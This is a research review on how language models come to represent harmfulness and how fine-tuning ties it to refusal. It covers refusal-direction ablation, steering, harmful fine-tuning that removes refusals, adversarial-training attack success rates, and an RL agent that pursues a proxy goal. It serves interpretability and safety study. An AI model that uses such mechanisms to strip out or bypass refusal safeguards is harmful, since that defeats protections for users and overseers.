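When fine-tuning begins, the base model already has many features, and gradient updates strengthen only those that are active on the new examples. If one of these active features represents harmfulness, refusal training can start connecting it to the output "Sorry" from the first example. Otherwise, training must also build that feature, and other features that are already active may become tied to refusal first.

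A model can "have" a property in three senses, which may begin to hold thousands of training steps apart. The property becomes *decodable* when a probe can predict it from the activations. Its *firing pattern settles* when the feature representing it responds to much the same text as it will at the end of training. It *affects outputs* when removing it changes what the model predicts. A property may become decodable, or its firing pattern may settle, without it ever affecting outputs.

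### Information the model cannot yet use

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) compares the first and third dates in a model with 32 billion parameters. The model has to report the location of a signal injected into its activations. After 8.4 billion training tokens, a probe could locate the signal 98.3% of the time, but the model answered correctly only 11.1% of the time, which was chance. By the end of pretraining, the probe's accuracy was 99.1% and the model's was 89.6%. The model therefore learned to report the location without any post-training.

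Even in the randomly initialised network, the same kind of probe scored 37.2%, compared with 11.3% when the labels were shuffled. The experimenters had put the information into the activations, and the random layers had not destroyed it. Information can therefore be decodable before the network has learned anything.

He et al. found a similar gap for a natural property, whether a subject is singular or plural. At step 512 of training, a probe could detect this from Pythia-6.9B's final activations, but the model's choice of verb did not yet reflect it. The probe learns its direction from the labels, whereas the model's choice between two verb forms depends only on the direction given by the difference between their unembedding rows. If the two directions are perpendicular, the probe can classify every subject correctly even though number has no effect on the choice of verb.

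The unembedding can cause part of this delay. When He and colleagues passed Pythia-1B's activations from step 256 through the unembedding from step 1,000, the loss on Wikipedia text in nine languages fell by 1.50 nats, which is equivalent to making the actual next token about 4.5 times as probable. For activations from step 512, the gain was only 0.15 nats, so the model's own unembedding at that step worked nearly as well as the later one. In Pythia-6.9B, however, no unembedding from an intermediate checkpoint expressed subject number as early as the probe detected it.

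Being able to decode a property early in training doesn't show how it affects the model's behaviour. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a 160-million-parameter model at a stage of training when it chose the right name only 31.7% of the time, which is worse than chance. One possible cause was a direction that encodes whether a name has appeared before. A probe could decode this direction, although the probe was fitted and tested on the same prompts. If the direction caused the errors, subtracting it should have raised accuracy. Instead, subtracting it once lowered accuracy to 29.0%, and subtracting four times as much lowered it to 23.0%.

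### Features that persist through pretraining

Stecher and colleagues studied when firing patterns settle. They trained separate SAEs on four layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven checkpoints, from random initialisation to the final step (143,000). They matched entries from successive checkpoints if the entries' activations had a correlation of at least 0.5. A feature counted as a *persistent carrier* if it remained stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after initialisation. Pythia-160M had 51 persistent carriers and Pythia-410M had 49.

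Most of the carriers (37 of the 51 and 29 of the 49) existed by step 1,000, within the first 1% of training. Pythia-160M was still a poor language model at that point, with a loss above 5 nats compared with about 2.9 at the end. The carriers' firing patterns already correlated strongly with their final ones, but their decoder directions were almost unrelated to the final directions and kept turning for the rest of training. The crosscoder studies of Pythia also found features that kept their identity while rotating. A binding that forms early therefore has to persist while the feature's direction changes.

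Features that fired on a wide range of text were much more likely to last. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the broadest quarter of features at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. This fits the update rule, since a feature that is active more often receives more updates, but Stecher and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. Individual carriers are hard to predict. A classifier that used six properties of the firing patterns at step 1,000 ranked a future carrier above another feature about 80% of the time, but only 4 of the 37 features it ranked highest, out of 3,198, became carriers.

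To test whether the carriers matter, Stecher and colleagues removed all of them at once from the final model and measured the rise in next-token loss. They compared this with the rise from removing equally large groups of *non-persistent roots*, whose firing patterns contain those of many narrower features, and *leaves*, whose firing patterns contain those of no other feature. In two further tests, they kept the carriers but reset either their decoder directions or their encoder weights to their values at step 1,000.

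| Change to the final model | Rise in loss, Pythia-160M (nats) | Rise in loss, Pythia-410M (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove persistent carriers | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Remove non-persistent roots | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Remove matched leaves | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| Restore the carriers' early decoder directions | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Restore the carriers' early encoder weights | 0.58 | 0.44 |

Removing the carriers did more damage than either of the other two removals in both models. In Pythia-160M, however, the 95% confidence intervals for carriers (0.51 to 1.26) and non-persistent roots (0.27 to 0.90) overlap, so the difference between the two is uncertain. The intervals for Pythia-410M are narrow and don't overlap.

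In the larger model, removing leaves did more damage than removing non-persistent roots, although leaves were supposed to provide a baseline near zero. A feature's place in the hierarchy therefore doesn't explain how much the model depends on it. Persistence is a better guide, but it may partly reflect size. A feature that accounts for much of the activation is more likely to reappear in separately trained SAEs, and removing it is also likely to do more damage. The groups were matched for number of features but not for their strength. In the seven models that Bernas and colleagues studied, a component's activation energy had a rank correlation of 0.85 to 0.96 with the loss's sensitivity to it, so strength could explain much of the gap.

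Stecher and colleagues infer from the restoration tests that the later adjustment of decoder directions accounts for most of the carriers' effect. But in both models, restoring the early directions did more damage than removing the carriers. Suppose a carrier has strength 1 along (1, 0) in the final model and originally pointed along (0, 1). Removing it shifts the activation by 1. Restoring the old direction removes (1, 0) and adds (0, 1), a shift of √2, or about 1.41. The extra damage could come simply from adding a vector that the final model isn't adapted to. Replacing the carriers' directions with random ones would show how much of the damage is due to the carriers' history.

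The restoration test is evidence that the final model cannot make good use of the early directions. It doesn't show that the features were useless at step 1,000, because the later layers at that checkpoint may have responded to the directions as they were then. To find when carriers begin to affect outputs, researchers have to ablate them in each checkpoint's own network. Stecher and colleagues did this too, and in Pythia-160M, removing the carriers hurt predictions more as training went on, apart from a dip in the effect at step 120,000. The effect therefore kept growing long after the carriers' firing patterns had settled.

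The SAEs are a weak point. Each dictionary for Pythia-160M had about 49,000 entries but learned them from at most 256,000 tokens. In the last layer that Stecher and colleagues examined in this model, replacing activations with the SAE's reconstruction was worse than replacing them with their average. Training that SAE on ten times as much text hardly helped. The increases in the table are measured against a model that already runs on SAE reconstructions, so those for Pythia-160M may start from a badly damaged baseline. The figures for Pythia-410M are more reliable, and the gap between carriers and non-persistent roots reappeared with every other random seed tried.

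Next-token loss is also a poor measure of what a feature can do for a particular behaviour. In Pythia-160M, removing the 19 carriers that responded mostly to encoding errors, fragments of Chinese characters and similar artefacts raised the loss by 0.91 nats. Removing the other 32, which responded to things like word endings and discourse connectives, raised it by only 0.001. Stecher and colleagues argue that their result is not only about tokenisation, since all 51 features persist. That defends the claim about persistence, but it leaves little evidence that the interpretable carriers matter to the model's predictions.

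A feature can have an important effect on rare text while barely changing the average loss. One that lowers the loss by 2 nats on one token in a thousand changes the average by only 0.002 nats. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary text, so a harmfulness feature could matter a great deal to a few predictions without noticeably changing the average.

### How little of an activation can preserve the outputs

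The sparse masks that Bernas and colleagues fitted at successive checkpoints bear more directly on the third date. They masked the outputs of six MLP layers at eight checkpoints in each model, giving each component of an activation a weight z_i between 0 and 1. They chose the weights to minimise

preservation loss + λ Σ z_i

where λ sets the price of keeping a component. The preservation loss could measure either how badly the remaining components rebuilt the activation or how far they moved the model's predictions. Masks chosen to rebuild activations kept a median of 73.0% of the available budget, compared with the 6.6% that was enough to preserve predictions.

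The difference arises because later layers respond strongly to some directions and barely to others. For small errors, Bernas and colleagues show that

change in predictions ≈ ½ × sensitivity × squared size of the error

where sensitivity is the average response of the later layers to errors in those directions. An error with a squared size of 10 and a sensitivity of 0.001 changes the predictions by 0.005. An error one hundredth as large, in directions with a sensitivity of 1, changes them by 0.05. A mask that preserves predictions can therefore discard most of the activation as long as it keeps the sensitive directions.

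The small masks were less faithful than the large ones, however. They shifted the predictions by an amount equal to 2.0% of the original loss, compared with 0.9% for the large masks, and lowered accuracy by about twice as much. Bernas and colleagues used the same λ for both, even though the two preservation losses are on different scales, so a different λ would give different percentages. The results also varied widely between models. Masks that preserved predictions kept 0.6% of the budget in OLMo-1B and 46.6% in Pythia-70M.

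So little may also be enough simply because most information can bypass an MLP, whose output is only one of the terms that make up the residual stream. Among the masks that preserved predictions, 21.4% in OLMo-1B and 31.2% in ModernCamemBERT, a French language model, gave no component a weight above one half. In these cases, the model may hardly have needed the MLP's output for the predictions tested.

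A set of components can preserve a model's outputs without corresponding to human concepts. Suppose a model's refusal score is the sum of two features, harmfulness and medical content. A single component that carries only their sum preserves every score but represents neither feature by itself. Bernas and colleagues tried four mathematical ways of dividing activations. In Pythia-160M, the median share kept ranged from 11.6% to 30.6% depending on the method. Different sets of components can be sufficient for similar predictions, so we can't determine from sufficiency alone which of them, if any, the model uses as units.

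Between the first and last training checkpoints, the masks that preserved predictions grew by 25 to 32 percentage points of the budget in the three Pythia models but barely changed in OLMo-1B. At the chosen penalty on mask size, Pythia's predictions came to depend on more components. Bernas and colleagues fitted a new set of components at each checkpoint and did not match components across checkpoints, so they could not tell which ones became important or when.

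### Harmfulness directions in OLMo 3

In the exploratory forum report *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* (2026), Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi traced how OLMo 3 7B represents harmfulness, a property that matters for refusal. They used 39 checkpoints, from random initialisation through pretraining to the final Instruct model. They collected harmful prompts in seven categories, including violence, financial crime and privacy violation, and harmless prompts from a standard set of instructions. At each checkpoint, they subtracted the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. The resulting direction can be used both as a probe and for steering.

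AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so chance is 0.5. The probes already scored about 0.9 near initialisation, before the model could have learned what harm is. A random network still gives each token its own arbitrary vector. If words such as "steal" and "weapon" are more common in the harmful prompts, the two sets of prompts have different average vectors, and the probe can separate them by vocabulary alone.

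To test this explanation, Pace and colleagues had a language model reword the test prompts with different vocabulary. Early scores in some categories fell to between about 0.6 and 0.8, but violence and privacy stayed near the maximum even at initialisation, so other cues must have survived the rewording. On a benchmark that pairs harmful prompts with harmless versions of the same sentences, the random network scored close to chance and scores rose more steadily during training. When the harmless versions were also rephrased, early scores rose again, which suggests the probe was using sentence structure as well as vocabulary.

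These tests make it hard to tell when the harmfulness feature forms. Judging by the original prompts, it would seem to exist before training began. Only the benchmark with matched sentences gave a rising curve that looks like learning, and even that does not prove that the model represents harm as people understand it.

Pace and colleagues also applied each direction to other checkpoints. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 separated the prompts well throughout pretraining but less well after post-training. Directions from about step 80,000 onwards worked in both periods, and directions from post-training worked on pretraining checkpoints from about the same step onwards. This is some evidence that pretraining had established a lasting direction by about step 80,000. But the test used the original wording, so a direction that tracks vocabulary could also have transferred.

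Pace and colleagues steered the final Instruct model by adding directions from six checkpoints to its activations. Without steering, the model refused about 31% of a mixture of harmful and harmless questions. The earliest directions tended to make its output incoherent, and even when scaled to a suitable size, they didn't reliably control refusal. Directions from about step 100,000 onwards changed the refusal rate modestly and in the expected direction. Those from post-training were much more effective, and even small amounts could increase refusal greatly.

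The pretraining directions may have a weaker effect because the harmfulness direction changed during training, rather than because post-training strengthened the readout. Pace and colleagues found that this direction changed more between the base model and SFT than at any other transition. If the base model's direction is 60 degrees away from the final one, it would steer the final model only half as strongly, even if each checkpoint responded equally to its own direction. All the steering took place in the Instruct model, so the experiment also doesn't show whether the base model's outputs depended on harmfulness.

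Adding the harmfulness direction sometimes made the model refuse nearly everything, but subtracting it lowered the refusal rate only slightly. The direction may therefore be enough to trigger refusal without being the only thing that does. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that chat models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

The choice of layer may have affected the size of these effects. Pace and colleagues used layer 15 throughout because the probe scored best there in the Instruct model, but the best layer for probing need not be the best one for steering. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) found that, in three checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, probes for moral content worked best in the middle layers, while interventions had their largest effect in early layers. Its explanation is that the model stores moral information in the middle layers and uses it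 in the early ones. An early intervention may instead have a larger effect because it changes everything that later layers compute from the altered activation.

### What refusal training can build on

By the end of pretraining, OLMo 3 7B probably has directions related to harmfulness that refusal training could use. This doesn't show that those directions are already tied to refusal, or that the final model refuses because of the same feature. To find out how much the base model's outputs already depend on harmfulness, researchers would need to ablate, at each pretraining checkpoint, the harmfulness direction found in that checkpoint and measure the change in the log-odds of "Sorry" over "Sure". The log-odds could reveal a weak connection even in a model that never refuses.

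Stecher and colleagues predict that fine-tuning rotates features' decoder directions but leaves their firing patterns intact. The large shift in OLMo 3's harmfulness direction at SFT fits the predicted rotation. Testing whether the firing pattern stays intact requires checking whether the same prompts activate the feature before and after SFT.

Researchers could also test whether pretraining makes refusal more likely to depend on harmfulness by running the same refusal training from several pretraining checkpoints. Words associated with harm are available to a model from its first step and are easy to decode in an early checkpoint, but harmfulness itself may not be. Refusal training would then strengthen the effect of those words, and the model would probably refuse to explain how to "kill the lights" but comply with a harmful request in unfamiliar language. Starting from a later checkpoint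 should reduce both errors if the model has by then formed a feature that responds to harm itself. This improvement may come late in pretraining, however, as RoBERTa's preference for grammatical features over superficial cues did.

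## How fine-tuning connects harmfulness to refusal

The usual explanation of refusal has three steps. A base model learns to represent harm because its training text discusses it. Fine-tuning then trains the model on examples of an assistant refusing harmful requests. Gradient updates strengthen the effect of the features active on those requests, until the later layers produce a refusal when the model represents a request as harmful. Any of these steps could be wrong. The base model might represent little more than the words associated with harm, it might already refuse before fine-tuning, or fine-tuning might tie refusal to a different feature.

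### Harmfulness and refusal in chat models

A chat model reads each request inside a template, which adds a few fixed markers after the user's text to show that the assistant's turn is beginning. Zhao and colleagues compared the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last marker, where the model starts its answer. They used Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B. Harmfulness and refusal usually occur together, so they looked at the exceptions, which were harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. They scored each activation h by

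s = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_accepted harmless)

where each μ is the average activation for one of the two ordinary cases and cos is cosine similarity. An accepted harmful request should have a positive score if the activation mainly encodes harmfulness and a negative one if it mainly encodes refusal. At the end of the request, these scores were mostly positive, and those of refused harmless requests were mostly negative. At the last marker, both signs were reversed.

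The result at the last marker is unsurprising, because the model generates the first word of its answer there. The result at the end of the request is more informative, because the activation there reflects how harmful the request is even when the answer doesn't.

Steering provided causal evidence. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. To separate the two directions, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". In Qwen2, steering a harmless request towards harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering it towards refusal generally didn't change the answer.

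The harmfulness direction therefore pushes towards refusal on an ordinary request and towards an affirmative answer on this question. Its effect depends on the task in the prompt, as we would expect if later layers use the feature for several purposes. The evidence about the refusal direction is less clear, because "No" is the correct answer to the added question and the direction may favour negative replies in general.

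The connection between harmfulness and refusal can fail at different points. Some prompts designed to get around refusal lowered the refusal score but left the harmfulness score high, while certain persuasive rewordings lowered the harmfulness score itself.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) suggests that refusal uses only a small part of what a model represents about right and wrong. It reports that a three-dimensional set of moral directions settles during pretraining and that post-training rotates it once, by about 40 degrees. Moral judgments draw on much of this set, but refusal depends specifically on harm. In OLMo, the cosine similarity between the direction for deciding to refuse and the direction for judging an action wrong was between -0.10 and 0.10. However, the threshold for distinguishing a similarity from chance was 0.41, so the comparison would have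 missed a moderate connection.

### Refusal before fine-tuning

These results come mainly from finished chat models, so they cannot show what fine-tuning added. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) took refusal directions from chat models and looked for them in the corresponding base models. The base models' activations also pointed along these directions on harmful prompts, and much less on harmless ones. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning repurposes an existing representation.

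Their test cannot distinguish an existing refusal feature from an existing harmfulness feature. They, and many researchers since, calculate a refusal direction with the same subtraction of averages that Pace and colleagues used for harmfulness. In a chat model, the resulting difference can include both features. Suppose it is (2, 2.8), where the first number is harmfulness and the second is refusal, and the base model's difference is (2, 0.2). The base model's difference still has a strength of 1.3 along the chat model's direction, mostly because of harmfulness.

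The stronger evidence comes from behaviour. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Base LLMs refuse too* that three base models refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models. This contradicts Arditi and colleagues' statement that base models do not refuse harmful requests. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, adding the refusal direction raised the base model's refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%, and ablating it nearly eliminated refusals. Directions from the chat models also worked in the base models.

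Both models came out after ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may have included ChatGPT's refusals. Commenters on the report noted that the developers of Qwen2, a later version of Qwen, added instruction data and model-written text to its pretraining data, and that Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's. A "base" model trained on such data has already received some of what fine-tuning would provide.

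LLaMA 1 7B's pretraining data predate ChatGPT, yet the model refused about half of the harmful requests. It often claimed not to understand or not to be able to help, and ablating the refusal direction did not stop these refusals. In a follow-up check, Pythia 12B, whose training data are public, refused 13% of the requests. The rate rose to 100% when the prompt first described a polite and helpful assistant, although many of these refusals were also claims of incompetence. Ordinary text evidently teaches a model that an assistant might decline, and the wording of the prompt determines how strongly that affects the output.

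Testing whether the base model's refusals depend on harm also requires its refusal rate on harmless requests. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured both rates in Llama 3.1 8B. The base model refused 21% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, while a version trained with SFT refused 99% and 1%. In log-odds, the gap between the two rates was 3.3 in the base model and 9.2 after SFT. These gaps are rough because each 1% figure represents a single response, but they suggest that fine-tuning greatly strengthened an existing tendency to refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones.

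### Which directions transfer

Du and colleagues also tested whether directions from the base model could control the fine-tuned models. For truthfulness, they gave each model statements to label "TRUE" or "FALSE" and calculated the direction that separated true statements from false ones. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction moved the fine-tuned models' answers about as far as their own directions did. Across six sets of statements, the two effects never differed by more than 0.04 on a scale where 1 is a complete reversal.

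Refusal directions transferred much less well. The table shows what share of responses to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests began with a refusal phrase.

| Intervention | Base model | SFT model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, none | 21% | 99% | 98% |
| Ablate the base direction | 17% | 99% | 95% |
| Ablate the SFT direction | – | 79% | 36% |
| Ablate the Instruct direction | – | – | 1% |
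| Harmless requests, none | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Add the base direction | 59% | 85% | 8% |
| Add the SFT direction | – | 100% | 98% |
| Add the Instruct direction | – | – | 100% |

Du and colleagues conclude that the base direction generally doesn't transfer. That holds for the Instruct model, but adding the base direction made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests. The direction was therefore enough to cause refusal in the SFT model, although refusal there didn't depend on it. Even the SFT model's own direction was far from necessary, since ablating it left 79% of refusals in place.

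The SFT model in the table is Tülu 3, which another organisation trained from the same base as Meta's Instruct model. Instruct does not descend from Tülu 3. Because the table does not follow one model through successive stages of training, it cannot show whether SFT or a later stage changed the refusal direction.

The contrast with truthfulness is also weakened by a difference in the prompts. Every truthfulness prompt included four labelled examples, so all the models were performing the same task. The refusal prompts had no examples, and the base model mostly did something other than refuse. Its refusal direction may therefore have contained more harmfulness and less refusal, as in (2, 0.2) and (2, 2.8). If later layers respond only to the second entry, adding the chat direction raises the refusal score by 2.8 in either model, and adding the base direction raises it by 0.2. This would explain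 why Kissane and colleagues could transfer refusal from chat models to base models, while Du and colleagues had trouble with the reverse.

That explanation is incomplete, because the same base direction worked well in the SFT model but hardly at all in the Instruct model. The Instruct model's later layers must respond to it differently.

### More than one kind of refusal

Substantial evidence supports the claim that a single direction controls refusal. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. It also cites later studies that describe a cone of directions, several perpendicular directions or a more distributed representation.

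*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* suggests how to reconcile these findings. It examined eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, including declining to help with a crime and declining a request that lacks necessary information. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes had a cosine similarity of 0.92, while those for general safety and incomplete requests had a similarity of only 0.13. Yet steering along any of the directions made the model refuse more harmful requests, with a similar increase in refusals of harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in how the model worded its refusals, with some producing moral objections and others short expressions of confusion.

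Two dissimilar directions can have the same effect if they share a component that later layers respond to. For example, the directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.36, but adding either one raises the first entry by 0.6. If the first entry controls whether the model refuses and the others control the wording, both directions produce the same number of refusals, in different styles. The SAE features in the two models are consistent with this, since many kinds of refusal share a small set of features and a larger number are specific to a topic or style.

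Removing directions (ablation) showed differences that steering had not. In Gemma, removing a direction usually suppressed refusal, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of the time after the removal of directions for some kinds of request that posed no safety problem. Llama continued to refuse after a safety direction was removed, which suggests that it had other ways of producing refusals.

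*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) examined directions found at different stages of its training method. In the final checkpoints of Llama 3 8B and two Gemma 2 models, seven or eight directions per model were still more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Four to six of these, each added alone, brought compliance with harmless requests below 80%, but only two or three brought it below 10%. Several directions in one model can therefore be tied to refusal, with very different strengths.

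### Refusal by default

A model may also decline because it doesn't know the answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced this behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found features for declining to answer that were active by default when a user asked a question. If the question named someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppressed these default features and the model answered. If the name was unfamiliar, the default features stayed active and the model declined. When the researchers artificially activated the known-entity features, the model invented an answer about the unfamiliar person.

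The known-entity features thus make refusal less likely. Suppose the default contributes 2 to a refusal score and an active known-entity feature contributes −3. For a question about Michael Jordan, the score is −1, so the model answers. Ablating the feature would raise the score to 2, and the model would refuse. Ablating it on the unfamiliar name would change nothing, because the feature isn't active there.

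The interventions support this account for the prompts that the researchers tested in one finished model. The circuit comes from a simplified replacement for parts of the network, so some of its connections may be missing or inaccurate. The researchers also did not follow the circuit through training. Pretraining plausibly supplies the recognition of familiar names and fine-tuning the default of declining, but the finished circuit would look the same if both had formed during fine-tuning.

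In 2024, researchers used sparse autoencoders trained on the Gemma 2 base model to find features that distinguish known from unknown entities. These features also affected refusal in the chat model, so fine-tuning appears to have used a distinction that the base model already made.

### What DPO did to toxic features

An early study of preference training suggested that a feature can remain in a model while its influence on behaviour weakens. In 2024, Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium with DPO to produce less toxic text. The vectors in its MLPs that promoted toxic words barely changed. According to Du and colleagues, the model had learned offsets spread across the network that bypassed those vectors. In this report's terms, training had mainly changed when the toxic features fired.

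Later neuron-level analyses upheld the finding that toxic features survive DPO but challenged this explanation of the drop in toxicity. Reduced activity in the most toxic neurons accounted for only a minority of DPO's effect, and most of the rest came from small changes in many other neurons. Some of these changes increased toxicity, but more of them reduced it. Lee and colleagues' study is therefore stronger evidence that the old features remained than that the model became less toxic by avoiding them. It also examined toxic continuations in a small model rather than refusals of requests.

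### How the training objective matters

In 2026, researchers compared plain SFT, SFT on examples that included written reasoning, and ORPO, a preference method that combines imitation of chosen responses with a penalty on rejected ones. They trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B on 16,000 ordinary examples and 4,000 safety examples. In all three models, the refusal directions from plain SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from SFT with reasoning.

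The parts of the network that controlled refusal also differed. In Llama, an attention head had the largest effect after plain SFT, while several MLPs shared the effect after ORPO. In Qwen, MLPs had the largest effect after all three kinds of training. The training objective can therefore change how a model carries out refusal, but the result also depends on the model.

This comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the training objective. Adding reasoning changes the text the model learns to imitate, and ORPO also trains the model on rejected responses, which SFT does not use. Under the update rules described earlier, either difference could strengthen different features even with identical prompts.

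Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, compared successive checkpoints of Mistral 7B under two kinds of training. Ordinary SFT trained the model on general conversations, while R2D2 repeatedly updated a set of adversarial prompts and trained the model to refuse them. The table shows how often a fixed set of attacks succeeded and how often the model refused safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. The reference checkpoint is step 30 for R2D2 and step 5 for SFT.

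| Checkpoint | Attacks succeed, R2D2 | Attacks succeed, SFT | Safe prompts refused, R2D2 | Safe prompts refused, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0% | 64.0% | 100% | 28.4% |
| Step 50 | 0% | 50.5% | 100% | 6.4% |
| Step 100 | 0% | 57.0% | 100% | 8.0% |
| Step 250 | 3.5% | 58.8% | 66.4% | 7.6% |
| Step 500 | 25.0% | 57.8% | 22.8% | 7.6% |

At step 50, the R2D2 model resisted every attack in the fixed set, but it also failed to give a useful answer to any of 60 harmless test prompts. Because the model refused safe prompts too, harmfulness could have little effect on whether it refused. Refusal became selective only later, and by then more attacks succeeded. When Lan and colleagues generated new attacks for each checkpoint, the success rate reached 41.5% at step 250 and 61.3% at step 500. The early checkpoints resemble the worked example with the request feature, in which training first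 raised the refusal score for every request and later separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Lan and colleagues did not test whether the same mechanism was responsible.

At each checkpoint, the researchers also looked for the layer and token position whose direction best controlled refusal. They excluded directions whose removal changed the model's predictions on safe prompts too much. Under R2D2, the best direction was in a late layer up to step 100 and in an early layer afterwards. Under SFT, this shift happened sooner. The number of dimensions involved stayed nearly constant, and the directions rotated more under SFT even though that model was less robust. Neither extra dimensions nor the amount of rotation can therefore explain R2D2's resistance to attacks.

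The best layer can change even if refusal has not moved. Suppose the best late layer scores 0.80 and the best early layer scores 0.78. If training lowers the late layer's score to 0.76 and leaves the other unchanged, the best layer is now an early one, although both layers control refusal almost as well as before. Scores for every layer at each checkpoint would show whether this happened. The experiment also used one model and one random seed.

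Intervening on the selected directions could restore refusal at late R2D2 checkpoints, but it also increased refusals of safe prompts and made answers less useful. Even the best direction Lan and colleagues found was tied to more than the refusal of harmful requests.

### How the binding weakens

If fine-tuning strengthened the effect of harmfulness on refusal, further fine-tuning should be able to weaken it. Zhao and colleagues trained chat models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to accept harmful requests they had not seen in training, but the harmfulness scores of those requests hardly changed. The researchers report a similar result for the refusal representation, so part of the change may be in how later layers respond to that representation.

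*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* reports a similar result in models that write code. After fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples, three models complied with 97% to 98% of the harmful requests in one benchmark. Linear probes on the models' late layers could still separate harmful from harmless requests, with AUROC above 0.97. In five models, the probability of opening with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07.

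The researchers trained new probes for each checkpoint, so the probes do not show that the original feature survived intact. The harmfulness directions rotated by 54.4 degrees on average, and by as much as 72 degrees in Llama 3.2 3B. After a rotation of 54.4 degrees, later layers that responded only to the old direction would receive 58% of the original signal. Rotation alone could therefore explain some of the lost refusals, even if the readout did not change.

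The rotation might instead result from losing refusal. The probes used activations at the last token of the prompt, which Zhao and colleagues found mainly reflect refusal. Suppose the average difference between harmful and harmless requests was (2, 2.8) before fine-tuning, with harmfulness first and refusal second. If fine-tuning removes only the refusal part, the difference becomes (2, 0). Its direction has rotated by 54.5 degrees, although the harmfulness feature has not moved.

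Measuring the rotation at the end of the user's request would help distinguish these explanations. If the direction rotates much less there, most of the change probably concerns refusal. Researchers could also copy activations from that position between the original and fine-tuned models. If the original model refuses when given the fine-tuned model's activations, its readout can still use them, so the failure must occur later in processing. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* adds a test of whether a direction extracted from the fine-tuned model still controls refusal in that model.

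The code study identified neurons that distinguished harmful from harmless requests and found that fine-tuning reduced the activity of 44% to 55% of them, depending on the model. Random changes would also have reduced activity in about half of them, so without a comparison group of other neurons, these figures are weak evidence that suppressing these neurons caused the loss of refusal.

The fine-tuned models could still refuse. The five models refused an average of 59% of safe prompts that resembled harmful ones, up from 4% before fine-tuning, while complying with 95% of harmful code requests. The two sets of prompts differ in subject as well as in harmfulness, so this does not prove that harmfulness now reduces refusal. But it shows that models can refuse fewer harmful requests while refusing more prompts of other kinds, which a test using only harmful requests would miss.

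A model can also open with a refusal and then comply. The study grouped 110 harmful requests by how likely one fine-tuned model was to begin with a refusal. For 22 of the 32 requests where this probability was at least 0.9, the model began by refusing but then produced harmful content. A score based only on "Sorry" and "Sure" would have counted these responses as refusals.

Training data can strengthen the two behaviours separately, because each token in an example contributes its own update. The researchers mixed eight safety examples into the harmful fine-tuning and kept the model's first-token probabilities close to the original model's. The models complied with an average of 62% of harmful code requests when the safety examples trained only the first token of the refusal, compared with 23% when the examples trained the complete refusal.

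## What reinforcement learning strengthens

A reward scores a whole response without indicating which features made it good. Under the RL update rule, a feature that only accompanies success therefore gains as much influence as an equally active feature that causes it, unless training includes cases where one is active without the other.

### An agent that ran past the coin

In a well-known demonstration, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which during training always stood at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. After 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agents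 still crossed the levels skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to pursue a different goal from the one that earned the reward.

In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so the agent would earn the same reward for seeking the coin as for moving right. Langosco and colleagues suggest that moving right was easier to learn. That would fit Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks rely more on the more available of two equally predictive features.

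An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it sometimes. *CoinRun* (2023), which proposes a remedy, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent may only have been better at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, 59% would have looked like partial success at learning the intended goal.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's two outputs separately. The *actor* chooses the moves, and the *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come. On 950 images from the game, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor had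 learned to move right, while the critic's estimate depended on the agent being near the wall. Training on one reward had therefore produced two different readouts from the same image-processing layers. These tests changed the images and not the activations, so they show which properties of the screen mattered but not which internal features represented them.

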